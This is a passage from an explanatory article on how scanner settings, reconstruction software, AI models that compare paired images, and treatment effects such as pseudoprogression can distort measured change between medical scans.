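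At a lower radiation dose, fewer X-rays reach the detector, which makes the image grainier and the outline of a small nodule less certain. This mostly adds random error, but it can also shift the average measurement if the software counts grain next to a nodule as part of it. Hospitals often compensate for a lower dose with a smoother kernel or stronger noise removal, so several settings may change at once.

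### PET timing and X-ray geometry

PET results usually take the form of a standardised uptake value (SUV), which adjusts for the patient's weight and the amount of tracer:

**SUV = radioactivity per gram of tissue / (injected radioactivity / body weight in grams)**

The SUV formula does not adjust for the wait between injection and scan. Many tumours keep taking up FDG, the radioactive sugar, for well over an hour. If a patient waits 60 minutes at the first visit and 90 at the second, perhaps because the scanner is running late, an unchanged tumour may have a higher SUV the second time.

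A new reconstruction method can have a similar effect. Blur in PET images spreads a small lesion's signal into the tissue around it, which lowers the signal's peak. Some newer methods model the blur and restore much of the signal. This raises the peak, most of all in small lesions, so a lesion can seem more active after a software upgrade.

On an ordinary chest X-ray, the main difficulty is geometry. The rays spread out from a point, so anything far from the detector casts a larger shadow:

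**magnification = source-to-detector distance / source-to-object distance**

For a standing X-ray, the patient usually faces the detector, with the heart close to it and the source about 180 cm away. If the heart is 8 cm from the detector, a heart 13 cm wide casts a shadow of 13.6 cm. At the bedside, the detector goes behind the patient's back and the source may be only 100 cm away. If the heart is 16 cm from the detector, the same heart casts a shadow of 15.5 cm. Fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient sits up and spreads along the back when the patient lies flat, so the same amount can look like a distinct pool one day and a general haze the next.

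### Reconstruction with AI

Many scanners now use neural networks to turn raw data into images. The networks remove noise, so scans can be faster or use less radiation, but removing noise can also change the measurements taken from the images.

In *Impact of AIR™ Recon DL on magnetic resonance imaging-based quantitative brain structure*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed brain scans of 74 healthy adults twice, once conventionally and once with a neural network made by GE. Both versions used the same raw data, so nothing about the patient or the scan could differ. Two doctors rated the network's images as better, but the hippocampus measured about 4% larger on them, and the thickness of the brain's outer layer differed significantly in 124 of 148 regions. The paper also reports that total brain volume fell by 21 ml, which is hard to reconcile with the 14 ml gain in grey matter and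 9 ml loss in white matter it reports.

In the study by Yushkevich and colleagues, people with mild cognitive impairment lost about 2% of the hippocampus a year. If a hospital turned on the network between two scans, its effect on the measured hippocampus could hide about two years of shrinkage at that rate. If the patient then moved to a hospital that didn't use the network, they could seem to lose two years' worth of hippocampal tissue at once.

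In CT the average effect seems smaller. The study with artificial nodules compared GE's AI reconstruction with a conventional method and found no significant effect on the average volume error. *Prospective evaluation of deep learning image reconstruction for Lung-RADS* compared the two approaches in patients. On low-dose scans, automatic diameters differed by 0.4 mm on average, but the 95% limits ran from −4.0 to 4.8 mm. About a fifth of nodules differed by more than 1.5 mm, which is enough to count as growth under Lung-RADS. The spread is so wide that the software probably outlined some nodules badly on one of the images.

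### Reconstruction that borrows from the earlier scan

A newer approach makes the two scans depend on each other. An MRI scanner collects many measurements of wave patterns, which a computer combines into an image. Collecting fewer measurements saves time but leaves gaps, and the patient's previous scan is an obvious source of information for filling them.

In *Accelerating MRI With Longitudinally‐Informed Latent Posterior Sampling*, Urman, Shah and colleagues (2026) do this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images. Their program first makes a rough picture from the new measurements and aligns the old scan to it. It then adds noise to a compressed version of the old scan. The less the old scan resembles the rough picture, the more noise the program adds, so that less of the old scan survives. The network removes the noise in steps, and at each step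 the program adjusts the image to fit the new measurements.

In one type of test, the program used the old scan and a ninth of the usual measurements to produce images about as good as those a version without the old scan produced from a seventh. In the areas where the two scans differed most, the old scan neither helped nor harmed on average.

Part of the old scan can show through in the new one. This happened with two earlier methods that Urman and colleagues tested. When they deliberately supplied a slice from the wrong place, one method produced what looked like the wrong old slice laid over the new scan. The overlay could be mistaken for a new abnormality. The opposite error may be harder to notice, because an image that looks too much like the old scan will make a patient look stable. The new program was much less prone to these errors and relied less on the old scan as the alignment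 got worse.

The evidence for this method is still limited, and the method could hide the change a doctor is looking for. The test set included only six patients, and the researchers created the faster scans by discarding data from ordinary ones. Good scores for a whole image can mask errors in the few places that have changed, so the researchers also scored small patches. But each patch was 32 pixels wide, much larger than many new multiple sclerosis lesions. In a child with a brain tumour, the program correctly showed the cavity left by a biopsy, but the base of the cavity became blurred when the program used only a thirtieth of the measurements.

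### A new version of the software

The software used to measure a scan can also affect the results. In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version* (2012), Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues processed the same 30 brain scans with different software versions, workstations and operating systems, and found significant differences in the results. In *Variability in Volumetric Measures Between Different Versions of FreeSurfer* (2026), Rizzo, Shimony and colleagues show that the problem persists. They scanned 18 healthy people twice in one session and found that switching from FreeSurfer 5.3 to 7.4 changed the measured volumes of brain regions more than repeating the scan did.

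Lung software has the same weakness. *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis*, a systematic review, found significant differences in nodule volume between programs in all but one of the studies that compared them, and even between versions of one program. *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization* tested two AI tools on the same scans from a German screening trial. For nodules of at least 34 mm³, the median volume was 63 mm³ with one tool and 85 mm³ with the other. The two tools' volumes still had a correlation of 0.95, so a high correlation does not show that tools are interchangeable.

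Scores from programs that rate how abnormal an image looks can change even more between software versions. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a tuberculosis program on the same chest X-rays of 2,708 people in Vietnam. The median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one. At the cutoff chosen for the old version, the old version correctly cleared 45.8% of people without tuberculosis and the new version only 23.1%. With a new cutoff, the two versions performed about equally well.

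One update of a program may raise its scores and the next may lower them. *CAD4TB software updates* reports median scores of 28, 35 and 11 for three successive versions of another tuberculosis program, although all three distinguished sick people from healthy ones about equally well. Both programs are meant for screening, not follow-up, but a doctor who compared a patient's scores from before and after an update could easily mistake the change in scale for a change in the lungs.

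Totals can also stay stable while individual results change. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a breast cancer program on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. These included the earlier mammograms of 200 women whose cancer was found only after a negative screening result or a false alarm. The old version gave 90 of these women the highest risk score and the new version gave it to 89, with 24 women dropping out of the top category and 23 entering it.

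The scanner's software may change even if the AI program stays the same. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated a manufacturer's update that made images sharper, and the balance between the unchanged AI program's missed cases and false alarms shifted abruptly. AI developers have little control over such updates. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK's breast screening programme, and found that image-processing versions and settings varied between machines and over time. It did not test how much this variation affected any AI program.

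A change of analysis software is easier to undo than a change of scanner. *Bringing AI to the clinic* recommends keeping old versions available, so that a radiologist can run last year's version on this year's scan and tell a change in the disease from a change in the network. The same approach rarely works for a new reconstruction method, because hospitals usually store the finished images and delete the raw data.

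## Models that read both images and describe the change

Some changes are hard to measure. Fluid in the lungs, for example, often appears on a chest X-ray as a haze without a clear edge, so radiologists describe it as better, worse or unchanged. Models that take both images as input can learn to do the same from labelled pairs or from radiologists' reports. Much of this research uses chest X-rays because large public collections include the reports. Without training on labelled pairs, these models tend to report change where radiologists see none, and some attempts at training have produced models that call everything stable.

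### One encoder for two images

A Siamese network, such as the one Işık and Eren trained on chest X-rays, passes both images through the same encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Identical images get identical features, so any difference between the two lists must come from the images. A second stage of the network then compares the lists.

Kim, Karaman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based inference of longitudinal image changes*, describe a simple version called LILAC. It subtracts one list from the other and adds up the differences, each multiplied by a learned weight:

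**predicted change = w · (f(second image) − f(first image))**

Here f is the encoder and w is the set of weights. The formula has no constant term, so identical images always give zero, and swapping the images reverses only the sign of the answer. LILAC therefore can't have the kind of bias that made one-sided registration programs measure shrinkage between two scans from the same day. *Brain-PACE* (2026), which adapts LILAC to measure the pace of brain ageing, adds two layers after the subtraction. Extra layers can capture more complicated patterns, but ordinary ones don't guarantee that swapping the images will reverse the sign.

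The simplest form of LILAC learns only to tell which of two images came first, so it needs no labels except the dates. On time-lapse pictures of embryos it reached an AUC of 0.989, and its only errors were on pairs close together in development. Another form estimates the time between two brain scans. In healthy people, mostly in their fifties to seventies, its typical error was 1.8 years. As with brain volume, comparing the scans directly was more accurate than measuring each one separately. Estimating the person's age from each scan and subtracting gave an error of 5.0 years, worse than the 3.5 years from always predicting zero.

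A third type of model predicts the change in a dementia score. Kim and colleagues also gave the model the person's sex and the time between scans, so that the image features would only need to account for decline beyond normal ageing. Its typical error was 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for separate estimates and 2.5 for always predicting no change.

A model that learns to order scans can use anything that changes consistently with time, whether or not it is disease. A scanner upgrade is one example, because it changes how every later scan looks. Kim and colleagues expect LILAC to ignore factors unrelated to its target, but an upgrade is related to time. Treatment can have a similar effect. *AI-based detection of temporal changes in MR-Linac images* describes a version of LILAC trained on 2,238 pairs of prostate scans taken during radiotherapy. Such a model can order the scans by recognising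 the effects of radiation, even if the cancer hasn't changed. The ordering task also has no "unchanged" answer, since one scan always came first.

### Matching image pairs to sentences

A vision-language model takes images and text together and can answer or report in words. One of the most widely used for paired X-rays is BioViL-T, published in 2023. *CheXTemporal* (Prakash, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An image encoder combines the features of the current X-ray with its differences from the earlier one and condenses the result into 128 numbers. A text encoder turns a sentence into another 128 numbers. During training, the model learns to produce similar numbers for an image pair and its report, and different numbers when the pair and report don't match.

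The model can then classify a change without ever having seen a labelled example, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The program compares the image pair with sentences such as "pleural effusion is worse" and "pleural effusion is stable" (a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung). It chooses the sentence with the highest cosine similarity:

**similarity = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|)**

The vector v represents the images, and the vector t represents the sentence. The similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

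### How often radiologists agree about change

To test such models, Prakash and colleagues asked radiologists to compare pairs of chest X-rays from 197 patients without seeing the reports. The radiologists labelled each of 11 types of finding as new, worse, stable, improved or resolved. A second radiologist then labelled some of the same cases without seeing the first labels.

In the 305 cases where each radiologist gave a single label, they agreed exactly 54.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.339:

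**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 32% of cases.

In about 108 of the 305 cases (78% of the disagreements), one radiologist chose "stable" and the other chose some kind of change. The radiologists chose opposite directions of change in only 11 cases. They agreed least about which findings were stable (kappa 0.26) and most about which were worse (kappa 0.45).

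Radiologists can agree much better about whether a finding is present than about whether it has changed. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), which used different X-rays and readers from the paired test, reported a kappa of 0.90 for pleural effusion and 0.89 for an enlarged heart. Readers in the paired test probably had difficulty deciding how much change was enough to matter, since the instructions defined "stable" only as no significant change.

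A single radiologist's label is therefore an uncertain reference. A model may be marked wrong for reporting a change that a second radiologist would also have seen, or marked right for missing it. One label per finding can also be too simple. In 251 of the 461 examples where a finding appeared in several places, it had changed differently among them, for example growing in one part of the lung while newly appearing in another.

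### Why untrained models rarely answer "stable"

BioViL-T labeled only 111 of the 1,239 single-label examples "stable", while the radiologists had labeled 509 of them stable. Its F1 score for stable findings was 0.145, which means that about 45 of its 111 "stable" labels were correct. It labeled about 464 of the 509 stable findings, or 91%, as changed. The other four untrained models scored lower on stable findings.

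An error on a stable finding always creates a false change, because the other four labels all describe change. Two X-rays of the same chest are never identical, so their features always differ a little, which also biases the model toward reporting change. The model has to learn how much difference to ignore, much as a growth measurement needs a smallest detectable change. Matching whole reports to image pairs apparently doesn't teach this well. Prakash and colleagues found that the original text encoder poorly separated sentences describing different changes in the same finding. In clinics where most patients are stable, a model biased toward reporting change would produce mostly false alarms.

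The scoring method may have exaggerated the problem. The researchers compared each image pair with 37 phrases and chose the category whose phrases gave the highest similarity. Fourteen of the phrases meant "worse" but only three meant "stable". If every phrase were equally likely to be the best match, the result would be "stable" 8% of the time, close to the 9% recorded for BioViL-T.

The phrase list probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays*, Ko, Jeon and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of 12 to 17 phrases per category, but their untrained baseline still often gave "stable" a low score for unchanged pleural effusions.

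Training on labelled changes helps. Prakash and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, to compare the written reports for each pair of X-rays and label the change in each finding. This produced 282,214 labelled examples, about half of them stable. The researchers trained two models on these labels. One was a simple classifier built on BioViL-T. The other, Prog-JEPA, added part of a general language model and learned to predict the features of the correct sentence. Their F1 scores against the radiologists' labels were:

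| Model | Improved | Stable | Worse | New | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T, untrained on changes | 0.297 | 0.145 | 0.417 | 0.212 | 0.175 |
| Simple classifier | 0.463 | 0.515 | 0.488 | 0.272 | 0.228 |
| Prog-JEPA | 0.370 | 0.612 | 0.436 | 0.308 | 0.244 |

Prog-JEPA was the best at recognising stable findings but did worse than the simple classifier on improvement and worsening. It was right on 48.1% of single-label examples, compared with the 41% that a program would have got right by always answering "stable".

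Labels taken from reports also reflect how radiologists word their findings. When the researchers checked 165 pairs of reports, MedGemma's change labels matched the text every time, but nobody compared them with the images. If a radiologist had described a slight increase as "stable", the model would have learned to do the same. A second language model's labels matched 80.1% of MedGemma's, and most of the mismatches were again between stable and changed.

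The way researchers extract labels can also make change look more or less common. In a separate experiment, Ko and colleagues searched the conclusions of reports from one Boston hospital for words such as "increase" and "resolve", and for the phrase "no interval change". They found twice as many reports of change as of no change. The search would miss any unchanged finding that a radiologist described in another way or left out.

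### Swapping the two images

A model can give the right answer without comparing the images properly. It might learn that large effusions are often described as worse, and then call every large effusion worse. Ko and colleagues check for this by giving the model the same two images in reverse order. Its answer should change from "worsened" to "improved", or remain "stable" if nothing changed between the scans.

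They tested several models on five findings, with three possible answers for each. The table gives average accuracy for BioViL-T, with every category counting equally:

| Version of BioViL-T | Normal order | Reversed order | Right both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained on changes | 37.4% | 38.4% | 11.8% |
| Trained on labelled pairs | 60.1% | 53.1% | 42.2% |
| Trained with TILA | 64.1% | 63.7% | 57.4% |

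Random guessing would be right 33% of the time with the images in one order and 11% in both orders, so the untrained model did little better than chance. The second version did much better, but when the images were swapped, it got about three in ten of its previously correct cases wrong. With TILA, the researchers' own training method, this fell to about one in ten.

TILA stands for Temporal Inversion-aware Learning and Alignment. It uses reversed pairs at three stages. While the model is learning to match images with reports, TILA also shows it each pair in reverse. If the report describes no change, the reversed pair should still match it. If the report describes a change, the reversed pair should not match. For a reversed image pair and a report, the penalty is:

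**loss = −log σ(z × (τ v·t − b))**

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the model learns τ and b during training. The value of z is +1 if the report belongs to that pair and describes no change, and −1 otherwise. The penalty is therefore lower for a close match when z is +1 and for a poor match when z is −1.

The second stage trains the model on pairs labelled improved, stable or worsened. It scores both orders and averages the penalties:

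**loss = ½ × [CE(normal-order prediction, label) + CE(reversed prediction, mirrored label)]**

CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The mirrored label swaps "improved" and "worsened" and leaves "stable" unchanged.

TILA then adds a penalty on the probabilities themselves:

**consistency loss = ‖p(normal) − S(p(reversed))‖²**

Here S swaps the probabilities of "improved" and "worsened". Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.1 for improved, 0.3 for stable and 0.6 for worsened. With the scans in reverse order, it should give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it rates "worsened" most likely in both orders, and the penalty is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Adding this penalty raised the share of answers that were correct in both orders from 53.1% to 57.4%, but lowered accuracy in the normal order from 65.2% to 64.1%.

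In use, the program can also run the images in both orders, mirror the result from the reversed order, and average the two results. LILAC's subtraction makes this unnecessary. BioViL-T needs the extra training because it treats the current image differently from the prior one.

A model can also pass the swap test by always answering "stable", even though it then never reports a change. Ko and colleagues found that models increasingly gave this answer if training introduced reversed pairs too early, so they trained with ordinary methods first and added the new penalties later.

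The assumption that healing is worsening in reverse doesn't always hold. A lung infection may clear and leave a scar, but a scar doesn't turn back into an infection. Changes after surgery aren't reversible either. Ko and colleagues accept this and recommend caution with such findings. They point out that the first stage doesn't depend on the assumption, because a reversed pair shouldn't match a report of change even if the reversal is medically impossible. The later stages do, but many common changes, such as those in the amount of fluid around a lung, are roughly reversible, and accuracy in the normal order rose for most findings. This is reasonable evidence that the assumption did little harm overall, though an average could hide harm to a few kinds of finding.

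Training a model to be consistent also doesn't teach it how much difference to ignore. In Prakash and colleagues' comparison of models with no training on labelled changes, a TILA model had an F1 score of 0.107 for stable findings, slightly below BioViL-T's 0.145, although it did somewhat better than BioViL-T on two other sets of X-rays.

### Putting a series in the wrong order

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test with series of X-rays and models that explain their reasoning in words. They had collected spoken explanations from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who also traced the parts of each image they were looking at. The researchers used these recordings to train a model called CheXthought-VLM. They then gave it and MedGemma 1.5 series of X-rays in the correct order, in reverse and in random order, with 100 cases for each. They counted how often each model described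 the course of the disease correctly:

| Order of the X-rays | MedGemma 1.5 | CheXthought-VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 95% |
| Reversed | 24% | 87% |
| Random | 43% | 80% |

MedGemma's accuracy fell by more than half when the series was in reverse order, even though Google had trained it on X-rays in time order. This suggests that it relied heavily on how a disease usually develops and too little on the images. A model like this could describe a typical recovery when the patient is getting worse, or a typical decline when the patient is recovering. Only 42% of MedGemma's answers mentioned any comparison over time, against 90% for CheXthought-VLM.

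CheXthought-VLM's lead may be smaller on X-rays from other collections. Its training and test X-rays came from the same public collection, although it had not seen the test patients' images before. On single X-rays from two other collections, CheXthought-VLM identified findings correctly 62.7% of the time and MedGemma 58.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A model that called every pair stable

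The opposite failure appeared in *TRACE* (Aranya and Desai, 2026). The model writes a sentence about each change and gives the coordinates of a box around the affected area, such as the right lung. It uses BioViL-T to encode each X-ray separately, then passes both sets of features to a language model, which has to compare them.

TRACE correctly classified 48.0% of 22,553 test pairs as improved, stable or worsened. A version trained without the boxes still received both images but called every pair stable, so it was right for the 43.8% that were stable. A version with boxes but no earlier image also called every pair stable.

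Aranya and Desai suggest that learning to draw boxes makes the model look at the same part of the body on both images. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. A simpler explanation for the failure is that just over half the training pairs were stable, so always answering "stable" was a safe guess for a model that had not learned to compare. Even the full model was only about four percentage points better than that guess.

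Scores on BLEU-4, a common measure of report quality, differed little despite this failure. BLEU-4 is based on how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference. The full model scored 0.260, and the version that never detected a change scored 0.240. Most of the wording in these short sentences is the same whatever has happened to the patient, so a single wrong word lowers the score only slightly.

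Replacing the language model changed the bias again, while the image encoder stayed the same:

| Language model | Overall accuracy | Worsening found | Improvement found | Stable pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 48.0% | 37.5% | 26.3% | 67.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0% | 73.6% | 57.9% | 15.7% |

The version with Mistral found about 2,800 more of the worsening cases, but it also reported change in about 5,100 more of the stable ones. The two versions' overall accuracy differed by only three points, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not learn that replacing one component could more than double the number of false reports of change.

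### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

A report generator writes a few letters or a word at a time, selecting each piece by its probability given the images, any other information and the text so far. Developers train it on radiologists' reports, which often contain phrases such as "unchanged from prior". If the model receives only the current image, it has no evidence for whether such a phrase is true, but its training still makes the phrase probable. It may then write "unchanged" or "increased" about a patient whose earlier scans it was not given, or who has none.

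In 2022 Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar tried to solve this by removing references to earlier scans from the training reports. This is difficult because ordinary adjectives can imply a comparison. Ko and colleagues needed similar rewriting for one of their tests and instructed a language model to remove words such as "persistent", but the worked example in their instructions still contained "persistent bilateral mid and lower zone hazy opacities".

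*A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work showing that models without earlier scans often invent references to them. More recent systems usually receive information from earlier exams. Those described in the review take the prior image, the prior report or both, and some also classify the change before writing or account for the time between scans.

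Supplying a prior creates other risks. A model that relies on the wording of an earlier report could repeat any mistake in it. Most of the generators in the review use only the latest prior, partly because older ones can mislead the model and partly to reduce computation. That choice could hide slow growth, as it did in the case of the missed lung metastasis. Some training sets leave out patients with no earlier scan, so a model trained only on those sets has no examples of cases in which the correct report makes no comparison.

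General-purpose models also invent findings on single images. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models with three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays. On normal X-rays, an automatic check detected invented findings in 54% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 89% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One kind of question asked for possible diagnoses, which invites speculation even when nothing is wrong. Narrow yes-or-no questions produced far fewer errors than open-ended ones. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, every model, including the one trained on radiologists' explanations, reported disease when it received no image.

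If a model invents a finding, such as a patch of pneumonia, on today's X-ray but not on last month's, comparing the two descriptions will falsely show new disease. Giving the model both images might prevent some of these errors, but neither study tested general-purpose models this way. Sharma and colleagues evaluated GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 only on single X-rays and left them out of the ordering test. Prakash and colleagues compared only models built for medical images. They also mention MI-CXR, a 2026 benchmark that tests reasoning across several intervals between X-rays.

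## Changes on the image that are not worsening disease

Even if a program aligns two scans, measures a lesion and describes the change correctly, the change may not mean that the disease has worsened. Tissue also swells and shrinks because of treatment, inflammation or dehydration. These changes are real, so better scanners and software will not remove them from the measurement. To distinguish them from progression, a doctor needs information that the images do not contain, especially which treatment the patient has had and when.

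### Swelling after radiotherapy to the brain

After surgery for glioblastoma, the most common cancer that starts in the brain, patients usually have six weeks of radiotherapy with the drug temozolomide. Doctors then look for regrowth on MRI with a contrast agent. The walls of healthy brain vessels, known as the blood–brain barrier, keep the agent in the blood. Where the barrier leaks, the agent seeps into the tissue, which looks bright on the scan, or enhances. A growing tumour makes the barrier leak, but so does radiation damage. According to *Imaging of GBM in the Age of Molecular Markers*, enhancement means only that something has disturbed the barrier. Software can therefore measure the bright area exactly and still get the size of the tumour wrong.

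Apparent tumour growth caused by treatment is called pseudoprogression. In glioblastoma it typically appears within 12 weeks of chemoradiotherapy, according to *Single Institution Retrospective Study to Determine Time to First True Progression*. It is more common when the tumour has MGMT methylation, a chemical change that silences a DNA-repair gene. *Clinical predictors of pseudoprogression in glioblastoma* reports pseudoprogression in 29.1% of 175 Dutch patients, while Heugenhauser, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric MRI-based response assessment and prognostic value in newly diagnosed glioblastoma*, found it in 17.5% of 137 Austrian patients.

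Only four of the 24 Austrian cases fell within the first 12 weeks, and the median was 19 weeks. The scan schedule may explain much of this. Patients had a scan about four weeks after radiotherapy and the next one three months later, at around 17 weeks, so swelling that began at eight weeks would usually have gone unseen until the 17-week scan.

Radiation necrosis, the death of tissue from radiation, tends to appear later and can also enhance and grow. It is a particular problem after stereotactic radiotherapy, which aims a high dose at a small target, such as a brain metastasis. Romano, Moltoni and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced MRI Time–Intensity Curve Analysis*, cite estimates that lesions enlarge in about a third of patients, usually between six weeks and 15 months after treatment, and that the treatment causes the enlargement in 30 to 75% of these cases.

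### Swelling during immunotherapy

Checkpoint inhibitors are drugs that remove a restraint on T cells. Immune cells and fluid then enter the tumours, which can enlarge known lesions and reveal deposits that were too small to see before, without the disease worsening. This happens in about 6% of treated patients, according to a pooled estimate in *Medical imaging in immunotherapy response evaluation* (Cui, Piao and Zhang, 2026).

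The rate of pseudoprogression depends on the cancer and on which patients are counted. *iRECIST* (Persigehl, Lennartz and Schwartz, 2020) reports about 7% in melanoma with one common drug, and between 0 and 3.2% in lung cancer. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors Beyond Progression in Various Solid Tumors* (Petrelli, Ghidini and colleagues, 2025) gives higher figures of 15 to 20% for melanoma and 2 to 7% for lung cancer. That review covered only patients who stayed on treatment after apparent progression, so it left out those whose tumours shrank without first appearing to progress.

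Pseudoprogression usually appears early. Wolfgang Kunz of Munich described 32 cases in the *Proceedings of the 22nd International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting* (2023). Twenty-six appeared at the first follow-up scan, and none appeared after the fourth.

### Shrinking brains and growing lymph nodes

In multiple sclerosis, a loss of brain volume can be mistaken for worsening disease. Inflamed brain tissue holds extra water and immune cells. A strong anti-inflammatory drug reduces this swelling, so the brain may shrink faster during the first six to twelve months of treatment, even as the disease is coming under control. Neurologists call this pseudoatrophy. Trial researchers often take a second baseline scan once the early shrinkage is over and measure later loss from that scan. Software that compares every scan with the pre-treatment scan will keep counting the lost fluid as lost tissue.

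Ordinary changes in hydration have a similar effect over hours. Going without fluids overnight and into the next day can shrink the brain by about half a percent, as much as some people with multiple sclerosis lose in a year. Unlike the jump after a scanner upgrade, this loss reverses when the person drinks. A patient who is dehydrated at one visit but not the next can therefore seem to have lost brain tissue and then regained it.

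In lung screening, the misleading change is often real growth of harmless tissue. Many small solid nodules are lymph nodes inside the lung. Nodules beside a fissure (a fold between the lung's lobes) make up as many as 28% of nodules found in screening, and most of them are lymph nodes. Snoeckx and colleagues warn that these nodes can grow as fast as cancers, so a volume doubling time can't show that a node is benign. A radiologist has to recognise the node by its appearance. A typical node is solid and sharply outlined, with a round, oval or polygonal shape. It measures no more than 12 mm and lies within 15 mm of the lung's lining, in the lower part of the chest. The lower position matters because most cancers that radiologists have mistaken for lymph nodes were in the upper lobes.

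### Rules that depend on treatment dates

Brain tumour trials use the RANO criteria (Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology). The original version compares later scans with one taken a day or two after surgery, so any swelling from radiotherapy counts as growth. The 2023 revision, RANO 2.0, moves the baseline to 21 to 35 days after radiotherapy. Progression then means growth of more than 25% in the product of two diameters, or more than 40% in volume (Sakata, Fushimi and colleagues, 2025, *RANO 2.0*). Within 12 weeks of radiotherapy, such growth is only preliminary progression until a second scan at least four weeks later confirms it. After 12 weeks, confirmation is usually optional.

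In a hypothetical case, a patient has 2.0 ml of enhancing tissue after surgery, 3.0 ml four weeks after radiotherapy and 3.1 ml at ten weeks. Software that applies the 40% rule using the scan after surgery as the baseline reports progression at four weeks, because the volume has risen by 50%. RANO 2.0 uses the four-week scan as the baseline, so the patient is stable. A volume of 4.4 ml at ten weeks would be preliminary progression, but the same volume at 20 weeks could count as progression immediately. The software needs the date radiotherapy ended to make these distinctions, and image files don't normally contain it.

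The AI also needs to know the type of treatment. *Neoadjuvant PD1 plus CTLA-4 immune checkpoint blockade in surgically resectable recurrent glioblastoma*, an immunotherapy trial, required confirmation of progression throughout the first six months of treatment.

Heugenhauser and colleagues measured how much the choice of rules matters by applying three sets to the same 137 patients. The third, modified RANO (mRANO), uses the later baseline and requires confirmation whenever progression is suspected:

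| Criteria | Baseline | Confirmation, as applied in the study | Progressive at 8 months | Median time to progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANO | After surgery | Within 12 weeks of radiotherapy | 51.8% | 7.9 months |
| RANO 2.0 | After radiotherapy | Within 12 weeks of radiotherapy | 38.7% | 9.7 months |
| mRANO | After radiotherapy | Always | 30.7% | 11.3 months |

RANO and RANO 2.0 differed mainly in the baseline, so RANO's earlier baseline probably accounts for most of the 18 extra patients it classified as progressive at eight months. Time to progression also correlated less strongly with survival under RANO (0.50) than under RANO 2.0 (0.66) or mRANO (0.70).

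The evidence for confirming every progression is weaker than it appears in the table. Heugenhauser and colleagues diagnosed pseudoprogression if the tumour grew by less than another 40% over the next four to eight weeks, so real progression with 30% growth would also have met this definition. Patients diagnosed with pseudoprogression lived for a median of 23.3 months and the others for 19.6 months, a difference that could be due to chance.

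For immunotherapy elsewhere in the body, the RECIST working group published iRECIST in 2017. Suppose the woman with bowel cancer were taking a checkpoint inhibitor, and her sum of diameters rose from 60 mm to 73 mm. This would be progression under RECIST 1.1, but unconfirmed progression under iRECIST, and if she feels well she can stay on the drug and have another scan four to eight weeks later. A further rise of at least 5 mm, to 78 mm or more, would confirm progression, and her doctors would date it to the earlier scan. If the sum stayed at 73 mm, the progression would remain unconfirmed. If it fell to 55 mm, which is 31% below her original 80 mm, she would have a partial response.

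Using iRECIST instead of RECIST 1.1 changes the result for few patients. *Comparison of RECIST 1.1 and iRECIST* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 11 studies with 6,210 patients and found that the date of progression differed in 3.9% of them. The average time without progression was 14 days longer under iRECIST.

A much larger figure comes from a study of melanoma and lung cancer cited by Cui and colleagues, in which 33.6% of patients with progression under RECIST 1.1 did not meet the iRECIST definition of confirmed progression. Progression also stays unconfirmed when a patient never has the second scan, and Cui and colleagues note that many patients get worse before it is due. Their review therefore goes too far in concluding that about one patient in three might have stopped an effective drug too early. In a pooled analysis of 14 trials that Park and colleagues discuss, almost 80%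 of patients with unconfirmed progression had no later confirmation.

PET might distinguish pseudoprogression from true progression sooner. Cui and colleagues regard growth in a lesion whose sugar uptake stays level or falls as a sign of pseudoprogression. However, Persigehl and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that the literature did not support using PET/CT to make this distinction.

### Contrast curves after radiotherapy for brain metastases

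Another approach is to track how the contrast agent enters the tissue. A growing tumour has many leaky vessels, so the agent should arrive quickly and may then wash out, while damaged tissue tends to collect it slowly. Romano and colleagues tested this on 51 brain metastases in 32 patients in Rome. All the patients had received stereotactic radiotherapy at least six months earlier, and ordinary MRI could not show whether the changes in their lesions were progression.

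The scanner took an image every 3.8 seconds for about eight minutes. Five neuroradiologists each outlined every lesion, and software plotted its brightness over time. The readers then sorted the curves by eye into four types and compared them with what happened to the lesions later:

| Curve | Treatment effect | Tumour progression |
|---|---|---|
| A: slow, steady rise | 17 | 0 |
| B: fast rise, then a slower rise | 18 | 3 |
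| C: fast rise, then level | 0 | 11 |
| D: fast rise, then a fall | 0 | 2 |

When the researchers counted types C and D as progression, sensitivity was 81.3% and specificity was 100%. With only 51 lesions, the 95% confidence intervals were 54 to 96% for sensitivity and 90 to 100% for specificity. All five readers agreed on whether each lesion counted as progression. But 21 lesions had type B curves, which the researchers consider indeterminate, so the method could clearly classify only the other 30.

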